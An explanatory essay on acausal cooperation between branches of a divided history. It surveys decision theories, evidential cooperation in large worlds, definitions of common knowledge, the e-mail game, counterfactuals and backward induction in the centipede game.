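# Acausal cooperation between possible worlds: what shared history and common knowledge contribute

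## What does it mean to cooperate with someone in another possible world?

Acausal cooperation is cooperation between agents who can neither affect each other nor communicate. Each does something that the other values, and neither finds out whether the other did its part. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and it interests mainly people who suspect that reality extends well beyond the part we can observe. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) is the starting point for much of the later work. It argues that if distant civilisations think about such problems roughly as we do, we have a reason to promote their values here, because our doing so makes it more likely that they promote ours there. Our choice cannot cause theirs, so much of the debate is about the sense in which it makes theirs more likely.

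### Far away, in another branch, or nowhere

An agent can be out of reach in three quite different ways.

Distance is one kind of separation. If space is infinite, or just much larger than the region we can see, other civilisations probably live where no signal from Earth will ever reach them. They are as real as we are and inhabit the same universe, but they share almost no history with us apart from whatever happened when the universe was very young.

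Another kind of possible world comes from Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Greaves, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, describes the resulting universe as a tree in which one past has several real futures. Physicists have not settled whether Everett was right. Oesterheld cites tentative polls in which between 10 and 50 per cent of them agreed with him.

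In the remaining kind of separation, the other world is merely possible. Greaves contrasts the Everettian tree with a chance theory, in which the same past also has several possible continuations, but only one of them happens and nobody lives in the others.

The word *branch* will stand for any one of several continuations of the same earlier history, whether it is an Everett branch or a merely possible course of events. The *branch point* is the moment up to which two branches have the same history. Each branch also has a *weight*, its share of the total: a probability if only one branch happens, and the squared quantum amplitude if they all do. (An amplitude is the number that quantum mechanics attaches to each outcome.)

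The two sorts of weight obey the same mathematics, but philosophers disagree about whether they should play the same role in decisions. Greaves illustrates the worry with a choice between a disaster in one branch and a disaster in another. Either choice leaves one branch with a disaster and one without, so it is unclear what grounds anyone could have for choosing. David Deutsch and David Wallace have argued that a rational agent should weigh outcomes by branch weight exactly as a gambler weighs them by chance. If they are right, someone making a decision before the branching has no practical reason to care whether all the branches will be real or only one.

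Afterwards, the difference determines whether there is anyone to cooperate with. Civilisations in distant regions and in other Everett branches exist and make choices. A civilisation that would have arisen if a coin had landed the other way makes no choices, so it will do nothing for us, whatever we do for it.

Modal realism, which David Lewis defended, removes this last problem. It holds that every possible world exists in the same way as our own, so the merely possible partner really exists. But Oesterheld points out that if everything possible happens somewhere no matter what anyone does, no action seems better than any other. It would be odd to defend cooperation by adopting modal realism, since that would leave nobody a reason to do anything, including cooperate.

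### The prisoner's dilemma, and playing it against a copy

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide separately whether to cooperate or defect. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give each player $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Each player therefore gets $1,000 more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both follow this reasoning, each gets $1,000 instead of the $1,000,000 they would have received if both had cooperated.

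Suppose now that the other player is an exact psychological copy of you in another room. You cannot talk, but you both know that you reason in the same way. If you are both deterministic and face identical circumstances, you will either both cooperate or both defect. Does that give you a reason to cooperate?

A causal decision theorist picks the act with the best effects. Her choice doesn't affect her copy, so she takes the extra $1,000 and defects, and her copy does the same.

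An evidential decision theorist picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had performed. She cooperates because learning that she had cooperated would also mean learning that her copy had, and that news is worth a million, while news of her defection is worth a thousand.

A functional decision theorist also cooperates, but for a different reason. She treats her decision as the output of a procedure and asks which output would have the best results if produced everywhere the procedure runs. Her copy runs the same procedure, so her decision settles what both of them do. Updateless decision theory is similar, but also requires an agent to follow the policy that looked best before she learned which situation she was in.

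That last argument depends entirely on the logical link between the two players, which is hard to define. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses diagrams of cause and effect to argue that choosing a policy instead of a single act does not by itself produce cooperation, because in an ordinary physical model one's own policy does not cause the twin's. One has to add the logical dependence as a further assumption, and doing so properly would require something like a formal theory of logical causation. The assumption seems harmless for exact copies, but it is much less clear what it means for two agents who are only somewhat alike.

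Evidential and functional decision theorists can also disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss an imaginary lesion that causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the usual reading, an evidential decision theorist abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion neither runs her decision procedure nor predicts its output. Some evidential theorists reply that the agent can already feel the urge to smoke, and that giving in to it is no further evidence of the lesion. The example is relevant to branches because their shared past is also a common cause. Two civilisations with the same ancestors might resemble each other in how they reason about decisions, as copies do, or only in other effects of their shared past, as two people with the same lesion do.

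The causal answer has substantial support among philosophers. Lewis showed in 1979 that the dilemma against a copy has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if she expects the player to leave a visible $1,000 behind. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent would take both the closed box and the $1,000, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20 per cent would take only the closed box. Specialists in decision theory leaned further towards taking both.

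Real people are not copies of each other, either. Douglas Hofstadter, who gave the name *superrationality* to cooperation among agents who reason alike, sent a game of this kind by letter to twenty friends and colleagues and published the results in 1983. In Oesterheld's simplified version, each player can either cooperate, which adds $2 to the payoff of each of the nineteen others, or defect, which adds $5 to their own. Everybody gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Hofstadter had hoped that most of his friends would see the argument for cooperating, but fourteen of the twenty defected, and several of the six cooperators gave reasons other than that argument, such as not wanting to go on record as a defector. This is more an anecdote than an experiment, but it suggests that clever people who receive the same letter won't necessarily choose alike.

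### Two branches and a coin

Suppose a civilisation's history divides at the toss of a fair coin into two branches, A and B, each with a weight of one half. The toss decides something important, and over the following centuries the people in A and the people in B come to value different things. Eventually each group must choose whether to keep its resources for its own purposes or give up 1 unit of what it values to produce 3 units of what the other group values.

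| | People in B give | People in B keep |
|---|---|---|
| **People in A give** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 1, B gains 3 |
| **People in A keep** | A gains 3, B loses 1 | no change for either |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each group does better by 1 unit if it keeps, whatever the other group does, yet both are better off if both give than if both keep.

When people in A give to people in B, they make something in A that people in B would be glad to have exist. The word "give" is slightly misleading, since nothing crosses from one branch to the other, and nobody in B will see the thing, use it or hear of it. A forest planted in A is a gain for people in B if they want great forests to exist, wherever they are, but it is worth nothing to them if they want to walk in it themselves.

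To cooperate this way, each group has to care about what happens in worlds it cannot reach. Oesterheld imagines a species, the Namuhs, who are even more inclined than humans to think about acausal cooperation but care only about other Namuhs. Namuhs could not exist under our laws of physics, so we can do nothing for them, however similar their reasoning is to ours. Most people would save a child drowning in front of them but give rather little to strangers overseas, which suggests that human concern fades with distance without vanishing. We don't know how much of that concern would extend to another branch.

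The exchange rate of 3 to 1 is also an assumption, and cooperation depends on it. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each ruling a universe with a hundred tons of steel. If the queen turns a ton of her steel into staples, she loses exactly as much as the king gains, so neither can benefit from a deal. The situation is different for someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. More effort there achieves almost nothing by her own values, but the same effort could do a great deal for agents who value art or knowledge. If one of those agents lives in a fascinating world full of misery, both gain when each works on the other's concern. The figures in the table assume two groups in this kind of position.

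They also assume that both groups exist. Suppose the coin is a quantum device and Everett's many-worlds interpretation is correct. Then A and B are both real, and if both groups give, both gain 2. If instead the toss had only one outcome, and it was A, then the people in B never existed, and people in A who give lose 1 unit and get nothing back. Some decision theorists think people in A should give anyway, because a policy of giving looked best before the coin landed, but that argument doesn't depend on anyone in B giving in return.

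The coin toss also matters to causal decision theorists. They see no point in cooperating with a copy that already exists, but they can see the point of committing to cooperate before the copying happens, because the commitment then causally affects every copy. Oesterheld notes that on Everett's view near-copies of each of us come into being all the time, so a causal decision theorist could commit today to cooperating with all the later versions of herself. In the example, the last generation before the toss could bind its descendants in both branches, but a commitment made in A after the toss would bind nobody in B. We and a civilisation in an unreachable galaxy have no shared ancestors who could have made such a commitment for us.

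### Correlation or prediction

Even if nobody made a commitment in time, people in A might still have either of two reasons to think that giving is correlated with receiving.

People in A might think that people in B are like them. If so, their own decision to give is evidence that people in B, who face the same choice and think about it in a similar way, also decide to give. One can measure the strength of this evidence as the probability that B's people give if A's people do, minus the probability that they give if A's people do not. The difference is 1 for exact copies and 0 for agents whose choices are unrelated. Cooperation on this basis is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL; Oesterheld called it multiverse-wide superrationality. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes the partners as similar agents with differing values. They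 must be similar for one's choice to be evidence about the other's, and they usually have nothing to trade unless their values differ.

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) suspects that agents' decisions are much more closely correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who do not. If so, the case for cooperation between A and B would be weaker, because their values have drifted apart.

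The other possible reason is that people in B can predict what people in A would do, and will give only if they predict that people in A would give. People in A then benefit from being the sort of people who can be correctly predicted to give. This is acausal trade in the strict sense. The traders need not resemble each other, but each needs a good model of the other; two computer programs, for instance, might each have the other's source code. Prediction is difficult here because each side is trying to predict a choice that depends on its own. Oesterheld treats superrational cooperation as the special case in which the traders' similarity correlates their choices directly, without explicit modelling. For that reason he recommends it to human beings, whereas writers on acausal trade have mostly had superintelligent machines in mind.

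Acausal trade and ECL also differ in whom one helps. An acausal trader helps agents whose help depends on hers. In ECL, I may help an agent who cannot help me, provided that my choice is evidence about the choices of someone else who can. This difference doesn't affect what A and B do when there are only two branches, but it does when there are many.

Whichever route they take, people in A need to know something about people in B, whom they cannot observe. But the two worlds share a past. Up to the day of the toss, B's science, languages, quarrels and books are also A's, so people in A know far more about B than anyone could know about a civilisation in a distant galaxy. What does that tell them about a choice made in B centuries later?

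It is also unclear how much each side must know about the other's knowledge. Hofstadter's players all received the same letter, and each could assume that the others had read it and were making the same assumption. Game theorists call a fact *common knowledge* when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. After the toss, nobody can send a letter to both A and B, and the closest substitute is whatever their ancestors left to both. Does that inheritance give them common knowledge, and if not, can they cooperate without it?

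## Does a shared past give separated agents common knowledge?

Suppose the last generation before the coin toss prepares for the split by writing a charter of promises about what people in A and people in B will do for each other. A speaker reads it aloud to the whole population, gathered in one hall. Everyone hears the promises and sees everyone else listening, so they all know the promises, know that the others know them, and know that the others know that they know. Do people in A and people in B still have common knowledge of the charter centuries later?

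Without the assembly, people might have had only *mutual knowledge*, which requires only that everyone know a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each know that their instructor will be late but may believe that nobody else knows. When one of them mentions it aloud, she tells the others nothing new about the instructor, but she makes the fact common knowledge.

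### A public event

Nobody can think an endless series of thoughts, so it may seem that nobody can have common knowledge. David Lewis answered this worry in *Convention* (1969) by finding a short list of conditions that generate the whole series. There must be some public event, such as the reading of the charter, that meets three conditions:

1. Everyone knows that the event occurred.
2. Anyone who knows that it occurred can tell that everyone knows it.
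3. Anyone who knows that it occurred can infer the fact in question, here that the ancestors made certain promises.

Lewis also assumed that people know they share the same "rationality, inductive standards and background information". So when one of them can draw a conclusion from the event, she knows the others can too.

Ruth, a member of the assembly, infers from the reading that the ancestors made the promises. She knows that Omar, another member, knows about the reading and reasons as she does, so she knows that he can infer this too. She also knows that Omar can reason the same way about her, so she knows that he knows that she knows. Every further link follows in the same way. Lewis thought of the links as implications of what people know, so nobody has to work through them. He was describing what people have reason to believe, and he later regretted the word "knowledge" because his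 conditions don't guarantee that the belief is true.

The charter gives both branches a shared event and a good deal of shared background information, but it is less clear that they will keep reasoning by the same standards. If people in A treat the promises as binding but suspect that people in B now see them as a curiosity, people in A can no longer assume that people in B draw the same conclusions from the charter.

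### States that nobody can rule out

Robert Aumann gave a different definition in 1976. He started from a list of *states*, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. He represented what a person knows by grouping together the states she cannot tell apart. These groups form her *information partition*. She knows a fact if it holds in every state in the group that contains the true state.

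Suppose Ruth and Omar are historians, and a city burned down in one of four decades. Ruth's source shows only whether the fire happened in the first two decades or the last two. Omar's source names the king at the time. One king reigned in decade 1, a second in decades 2 and 3, and a third in decade 4. Each historian knows what kind of source the other has.

| Decade of the fire | Decades Ruth thinks possible | Decades Omar thinks possible |
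|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 3, 4 | 4 |

Let E be the fact that the fire did not happen in decade 4, so E holds in states 1, 2 and 3, and let K(E) be the set of states in which both historians know E. From the table, K(E) contains states 1 and 2. K(K(E)), the set of states in which both know that both know E, contains only state 1, and K(K(K(E))) is empty. If the fire happened in decade 1, both historians know E and both know that both know it, but the third level fails because Ruth cannot rule out decade 2. If it was decade 2, Omar cannot rule out decade 3, and if it was decade 3, Ruth cannot rule out decade 4.

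With Aumann's test, we don't have to check the levels one by one. We start from the true state and add every state that either person cannot tell apart from it, then every state that either cannot tell apart from those, and so on until there is nothing left to add. The result is a cell of the *meet* of the two partitions, and a fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout that cell. Here the cell contains all four decades, so E is not common knowledge. If someone announces to both historians that the fire was not in decade 4, the cell shrinks to decades 1, 2 and 3, and E becomes common knowledge, although both historians already knew it.

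Aumann assumed that the partitions are themselves common knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so Ruth has to know which possibilities Omar can tell apart. People in A know this about people in B for the sources both inherited, but they don't know what people in B have discovered or destroyed since the toss.

### Messages that get lost or arrive late

Everyone in the assembly heard the charter together, but common knowledge is harder to get for people who have to rely on messages. In a well-known example, two generals camp on opposite hills. They will win if both attack at dawn, but if only one attacks, the enemy will defeat him. They can communicate only through a messenger, who has to cross the enemy camp and may not get through. The general who sends the first message can't count on the other until he receives a confirmation, the other can't count on him without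 knowing that the confirmation arrived, and so on. No number of messages gives them common knowledge that both will attack.

The Oxford thesis *Uncommon Knowledge* treats the conclusion that the generals should stay in camp as absurd. In one of its examples, they have to explain to their king that they lost the battle because they had exchanged only 17 messages. In another, an angel visits each general separately and truthfully says that the other will attack. Both then have a good reason to attack without knowing anything about what the other knows, because it is enough for each to believe that the other will attack.

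Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game is harder to dismiss. Two players, Row and Column, each choose a safe action or a bold one. On ordinary days, which are more likely than special ones, each player earns M if both play safe. On special days, each earns M if both are bold. On either kind of day, a player who is bold alone loses L, which is larger than M. All other payoffs are zero.

Only Row learns what kind of day it is. On special days, her computer sends a message to Column's computer, which replies automatically. Her computer acknowledges the reply, and the exchange continues until a message gets lost. Each message has the same small probability ε of getting lost.

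If Column receives nothing, it is probably an ordinary day, and he plays safe. Suppose it is a special day and Row gets no reply. Either her message got lost, which had probability ε, or Column's reply did, which had the slightly smaller probability (1 − ε)ε. She therefore thinks it more likely than not that Column received nothing and is playing safe. Since L is larger than M, she plays safe too. Column is in the same position if he receives one message and no second, because his reply probably failed to reach Row. The argument works equally well after 17 messages or a thousand. Rubinstein proved that in the only equilibrium in which Row plays safe on ordinary days, both players always play safe, however many messages arrive. (In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.)

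According to *Uncommon Knowledge*, real players still often coordinate on the bold action in the e-mail game, though less often than when they learn the facts openly. The thesis suggests that they have a rough idea of how many messages it takes before most people will act, and that they act when they have received about that many, without reasoning through the levels.

Rubinstein also noticed that the endless acknowledgements are partly to blame for the trouble. If both players are sure that Row's computer will send one message and Column's will reply once, there is an equilibrium in which a player who receives a message is bold, provided that (1 − ε)M > εL. With a 5 per cent chance of loss, that holds as long as L is less than 19 times M. People in A and B receive one broadcast from the past and can never acknowledge it, so their inability to correspond may be less of a handicap than it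 seems.

Even a message that is certain to arrive can fail to create common knowledge if its delivery time is uncertain. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses discovered this problem in a 1990 paper, and *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) illustrates it with a message that takes either one or two seconds. Suppose Alice sends the message to Bob, who doesn't know when she sent it. After two seconds, Alice knows that Bob has it. But he may have only just received it, and for all he knows it took one second, in which case Alice would not yet be sure that he had it. She has to wait another second before she knows that he knows that she knows he has it. Common knowledge requires every further level of this kind, and each takes longer to reach than the last, so Alice and Bob never attain it.

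This is because when a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so it cannot become common knowledge for Alice a moment before it does for Bob. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that in a broad class of settings with uncertain delays, a fact that is not common knowledge at the start never becomes common knowledge. Taken literally, this means that people can't acquire common knowledge in a video call, or even by shaking hands on a deal, since the time nerves take to carry signals is slightly uncertain. By that standard, the assembly did not acquire common knowledge of the charter either.

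Gonczarowski and Moses conclude that the problem lies in the definition. They propose defining common knowledge by what each person knows when a particular event happens to her, instead of by what everyone knows at one time. Alice's message is common knowledge in their sense if, when she sends it, she knows that Bob will know, when he receives it, that she knew its content when she sent it, and so on. They prove that a message becomes common knowledge in this way if and only if sending and receiving *co-occur*, meaning that in every possible history either both happen, at whatever times, or neither does.

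Their most extreme example comes from the film *Back to the Future II*. Doc Brown sends a letter in 1885, and Western Union delivers it to Marty McFly in 1955, decades after Doc Brown's death. Under the new definition, the two men have common knowledge of its contents. A charter left by one's ancestors is much like that letter but has two addressees.

The new definition handles delayed messages but not lost ones. If a letter might get lost, sending and receiving it do not co-occur, so Rubinstein's players lack common knowledge on this definition too.

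### Doubts about whether anyone has it

In *Uncommon Knowledge*, an article with the same title and central argument as the Oxford thesis, Lederman (2017) argues that people lack common knowledge even of things in plain view, and probably never have it. He accepts that a person can know infinitely many things. For example, he knows, for every number n above zero, that there are not exactly n unicorns.

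His example is a game show with two contestants, Roman and Columba, who are perfect reasoners. The hosts show them a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, and then a second boat with a mast 300 cm tall. If both contestants press a button and the second mast is taller than the first, each wins $1,000. A contestant who presses alone, or who presses when the second mast is not taller, pays $100. Both can easily see that the second mast is taller.

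But things look slightly different to different people. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 299 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew it would look 298 cm tall to him. After 200 steps the height is down to 100 cm. So Roman cannot rule out that Columba cannot rule out that Roman cannot rule out, and so on, that the mast looks no taller than the toy's. The argument works even if each contestant knows their own mind perfectly, because it requires only a little ignorance about the other's.

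The argument fails only if one of its steps does, which would require a height at which Roman can be certain that the mast doesn't look even slightly shorter to Columba. The thesis discusses a similar case with a sapling and rejects a related objection, which would require people's judgements of height to become perfectly precise around one particular height. Still, the argument depends on a claim about perception, so it is less clear how it applies to a written promise. People in A and people in B could have exact copies of the charter, but they would have to interpret it, and how strictly a promise binds is a matter of degree, like the height of a mast.

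If Lederman is right, people in A and people in B lack common knowledge, but so do any two people in the same room. People in the same room cooperate all the time, so a lack of common knowledge can't be what makes cooperation between branches hard. The thesis explains everyday coordination by our experience of what others tend to do in familiar situations. People in A have no experience of dealing with people in B, although they know a great deal about how their common ancestors behaved.

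### Two models of A and B

None of these authors discusses branches of a divided history. The two models below, which apply their definitions to A and B, are new work and lead to opposite answers.

Suppose Everett was right and the coin was a quantum device. One state then describes the whole tree, including the common past and what happened in A and B. People in A and people in B are agents in the same state, as Ruth and Omar were, so it makes sense to ask what each group knows about the other's knowledge. Suppose also that both groups know that both branches exist, that the charter is certain to survive in each, and that they still reason alike. The reading of the charter then meets Lewis's conditions. Everyone in A knows about it and can tell that everyone in B does too, and vice versa. It doesn't matter if people in A open the charter in one century and people in B in another, because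 both events occur in the same state.

This makes only the past, and whatever follows from it, common knowledge between A and B. If people in A cure a disease after the toss, nobody in B knows about the cure.

The requirement that each group know of the other is hard to meet. Physicists today have not settled whether Everett was right. If people in A have not settled it either, they can't rule out that only their branch is real, in which case there is nobody in B to know about the charter. People in A therefore don't know that people in B know about it, however well both archives have survived.

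Now suppose that the toss has only one outcome. There are two alternative states, one in which the coin landed heads and people in A exist, and one in which it landed tails and people in B exist. In each state, the people who exist have common knowledge of the charter among themselves, but no state contains both groups. The operator K picks out the states in which certain agents know something, and in each state those agents all belong to the same world. People in A and people in B therefore cannot have knowledge of each other's knowledge in any state. Co-occurrence also fails completely, since people in B never open the charter in any history in which people in A do.

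People in A may still say that people in B would have known about the charter if the coin had landed tails. This claim is about a state that nobody reached, and it needs its own defence.

### When strong belief is enough

Archives can burn, so even if people in A are certain that B exists, they can't be certain that people in B still have the charter. The two groups therefore don't have common knowledge that both have it. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet defined a weaker condition in 1989. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone believes it with probability at least p, and so on.

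Suppose each branch keeps its records with probability 0.95, independently of the other, and people in both branches take this for granted. Let F be the claim that both branches have kept their records. People in A who still have the charter know that A kept its records and think it 95 per cent likely that B did, so they believe F with probability 0.95. People in B who still have the charter do too. So whenever F is true, everyone believes F with probability 0.95.

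At the next level, people in A reason that if F is true, everyone believes it with probability 0.95. Since they think F is 95 per cent likely, they think it at least 95 per cent likely that everyone believes F with that probability. The same reasoning applies at every higher level, so F is common 0.95-belief whenever it is true.

Confidence does not shrink from 0.95 to about 0.90 and then to 0.86 as the levels rise, because there are only two archives and further levels add no new way for things to go wrong. In the e-mail game, by contrast, each acknowledgement is another message that can get lost, and a player who gets no reply always thinks that her last message probably failed to arrive.

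Common p-belief can be enough for coordination. In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. Similarly, suppose the group in each branch can either build one half of a pair of monuments or spend its resources on something worth 3 for certain. The complete pair is worth 4 to each group, and one half alone is worth nothing. If q is the probability that the other group builds, building has an expected value of 4q, so a group should build only if q is at least 0.75. If every group that has the charter builds, then q is 0.95 for a group that has it. Building is then worth 0.95 × 4 = 3.8 in expectation, which is more than 3, so the group should build.

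An outcome in which both groups ignore the monuments and take the certain 3 would be just as stable. Common belief that both have a charter therefore helps only if the ancestors used the charter to recommend building. Each group must also be confident enough that the other exists. People in A should build only if they think Everett's interpretation is at least 79 per cent likely. If they give it a probability of one half, q falls to 0.475, which is too low.

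Experiments suggest that people care about what others know in games like this. Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and colleagues paired participants in an online game as a butcher and a baker, who could try to make hot dogs and buns together or work alone for a smaller but certain profit. Some players learned only that they could earn more by working together. Others also learned that their partner knew this, or that their partner knew that they knew it too. In the remaining condition, a loudspeaker broadcast the news to both. *How people use "common knowledge" to coordinate their actions* (Reuell, 2015) reports that about 15 per cent cooperated with private knowledge, about 50 per cent with shared knowledge and 85 per cent after the broadcast.

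Half of the players with shared knowledge took the risk, so common knowledge helped greatly but was not necessary. The result also fits the sceptics' view, since the loudspeaker may simply have made each player more confident that the other would cooperate. The charter serves as the loudspeaker for A and B, but the experiment did not test whether a broadcast would still help the listeners' distant descendants cooperate.

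### Why the dilemma remains

Thomas told Reuell that coordination poses a problem of knowledge, whereas altruism, in which one person accepts a loss to benefit another, poses a problem of motivation. The monuments raise the problem of knowledge, while the original choice between giving and keeping raises the problem of motivation.

People in A do better by keeping no matter what people in B do, so learning more about B doesn't change their best choice, even if it becomes common knowledge that people in B will give. Giving could be better only if the two groups' choices were correlated.

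Knowing each other well can even prevent people from cooperating, as David Hume showed with a story about two farmers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Alan's corn ripens before Fiona's, and each needs the other's help to bring in a full harvest. Fiona knows that Alan is rational and cares only about his own crop. If she helped him, he would have no reason to help her once his corn was in, so he would stay at home. She therefore doesn't help, and both lose part of their harvest. Her decision depends on what she thinks Alan would do if she helped him, and because she never does, neither finds out whether she was right.

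## Does common knowledge carry over to a world that did not happen?

The ancestors read the charter aloud before the coin toss. So even if the coin landed heads and the people in B never existed, it seems obvious that they would have known about the charter had it landed tails, assuming the past would have been the same in that case.

### The nearest world in which the coin landed tails

David Lewis defended that assumption as part of a general theory of counterfactuals, which are statements of the form "if X had happened, Y would have happened." In *Counterfactuals* (1973), he proposed, roughly, that such a statement is true if Y happens in the worlds where X happens and which otherwise most resemble ours. We find out whether people in B would have known about the charter by looking at the tails worlds most like the actual one.

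In "Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow" (1979), Lewis argued that the nearest world matches ours exactly until shortly before the difference and then develops under the same laws. If those laws are deterministic, the same past leads to the same toss, so a tails world with our past has to break a law somewhere. According to *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, Lewis gave great weight to resemblance in laws but thought the nearest world could still contain a small miracle, or violation of our laws. Without one, its past would have to differ from ours all the way back. If the toss is genuinely random, no miracle is needed, because the laws allow either result.

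Kit Fine raised a well-known objection to Lewis's theory. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he pressed it and the signal failed would be much more like ours than a world devastated by nuclear war. The theory therefore seems to imply that there would have been no war.

Lewis replied that resemblance depends most on avoiding large, widespread miracles, then on how much of space and time matches perfectly, then on avoiding small miracles, and little or not at all on approximate likeness. The world with the dead signal needs an extra miracle to stop the current, and it still doesn't match ours perfectly afterwards, because Nixon remembers pressing the button and has left a fingerprint on it. Removing every trace would take a large miracle. The world with the war needs only one small miracle, so it is nearer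 to ours.

Lewis hoped that this ranking would also explain why the future depends on the past and not the other way round. Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, argues that it fails to do so in many ordinary cases. His example is an egg cracked into a hot pan. If we make a tiny change to the molecules of the cooked egg and trace the consequences backwards, we can arrive at a world that matches ours after the change but in which nobody cracked the egg. That world has a bizarre past, but it too needs only a small miracle. This is a serious problem for Lewis's theory, but it matters less for A and B, because they have the same past by definition.

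The nearest tails worlds all contain the charter on the day of the toss. The archive burns down later in some of them, so people in A should say only that people in B would probably have known about the charter.

It is harder to say what people in B would have thought of the people who wrote the charter. Suppose it was common knowledge in the assembly that everyone there kept their promises. The charter survives a surprising event as long as nobody destroys it, but people may abandon a belief about each other's character because the event can give them a reason to do so.

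### A move that nobody expected

Game theorists have argued about this problem since the 1980s. Their standard example is the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal invented. The three-move version below uses the payoffs from *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998). Ann moves first, Bob second and Ann third. At each move, the player can stop the game or continue.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
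|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at move 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at move 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at move 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Ann continues at move 3 | 3 | 6 |

We can solve the game from the end, a method called *backward induction*. At move 3 Ann would stop and get 4 instead of 3. Bob can foresee this, so at move 2 he would stop and get 4 instead of 3. Ann can foresee that too, so she stops at move 1 and gets 2 instead of 1. Both of them would have done better if the game had gone on to move 3.

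Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games like this, where players take turns and can see every earlier move. He assumed *substantive rationality*, meaning that each player would choose rationally at each of their turns, even one they know will never come. He also assumed that this is common knowledge at the start.

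In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), Robert Stalnaker denied that common knowledge of the players' rationality has to persist after a surprising move. Suppose Bob is sure that Ann will stop, but she continues. Pacuit and Roy, in lecture slides about a similar game, point out that either Ann made a mistake or she doesn't think about Bob the way he supposed. In both cases, their rationality is no longer common knowledge.

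Bob now has to guess what Ann will do at move 3. If he thinks she will continue again with probability r, continuing is worth 3(1 − r) + 6r = 3 + 3r to him. Stopping is worth 4, so he should continue if r is greater than one third. On Aumann's assumption, r is still zero and Bob stops, but on Stalnaker's he can rationally continue or stop, depending on how he explains why Ann continued.

Aumann proved in 1998 that Ann won't try to exploit this by continuing, in the hope that Bob will continue too, and then stopping at move 3 with 4. The proof assumes it is common knowledge at the start that both will choose rationally at the turns they actually get, but it assumes nothing about how anyone would behave at a turn that never comes. If the game reached move 3, Ann would stop there. Bob would have known this at move 2 and stopped first, so the game never reaches move 3. Ann knows that too, so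 she stops at move 1. In this game, Aumann and Stalnaker disagree only about what Bob would have done if Ann had continued.

With other payoffs they disagree about the outcome as well. Suppose both players get 2 if Ann stops at move 1, 1 if Bob stops at move 2, nothing if Ann stops at move 3, and 3 if nobody stops. Under backward induction, both players now always continue. But suppose Bob expects Ann to stop at move 1. If she continued, he would conclude that she acts erratically and might stop at move 3, leaving him with nothing, so he would stop and take 1. Ann knows this, so she stops at move 1 and takes 2, although she would have continued at move 3. Both players would choose rationally at every move, given what they would believe at that point, yet they get 2 each instead of 3.

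Binmore, in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, had questioned Aumann's conclusion as early as 1987. He believes it is now generally accepted that rational players need not stick to backward induction once someone has departed from it. A later article, *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), argues that Aumann's claim can be justified if we suitably reinterpret "knowledge". The word matters because a person can be certain of something false but cannot know it. Asheim (1999) contrasts Aumann's theorem with Elchanan Ben-Porath's opposite conclusion, which assumed common certainty of rationality instead of common knowledge. Players who are only certain can turn out to be wrong and then have to change their minds.

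### Knowledge under a hypothesis

Settling what Bob would think requires a way to describe what he would have known in a situation that never arose. In *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, Samet (1993) argued that the usual models lack one, because they only assign each player a strategy, which includes moves the player will never make. In his example, Alice can end the game with 2 for each player or let Bob choose between 1 each and 3 each. If Alice thinks Bob would choose 1 each, she ends the game. Bob's choice would have been irrational, but he never makes it, so nobody behaves irrationally. The usual models can include Bob's strategy, but they cannot connect it to the claim that he would have acted irrationally.

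Samet's solution is a rule that takes a person's actual state of mind and a hypothesis, and returns the state of mind she would have had if the hypothesis were true. For example, the historian Ruth has a source that shows only whether a fire happened in decades 1–2 or 3–4. Suppose it points to decades 1–2. If the fire had happened in decade 4, the source would have pointed to decades 3–4, so she would have known that the fire happened in one of those two decades. This is her *hypothetical knowledge*. The rule leaves her state of mind unchanged for any hypothesis she already considers possible, such as decade 2.

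Samet used this rule to show that common knowledge of rational behaviour does not guarantee backward induction, even if everyone also knows that each player expects to choose rationally at all of their own turns. Ann may know that Bob expects this of himself and still think that he would choose badly if his turn came.

A chain of hypotheses, which Samet called *common hypothesis*, does guarantee the backward induction outcome. In the centipede game, Ann must think that if she continued, Bob would choose rationally, and would himself think that if he continued, she would choose rationally at move 3. Samet also proved that, under this condition, the players must suppose that somebody has acted irrationally at any point that backward induction would never reach. So if Ann continues, Bob has to think that she has just acted irrationally, yet will choose rationally at her next turn.

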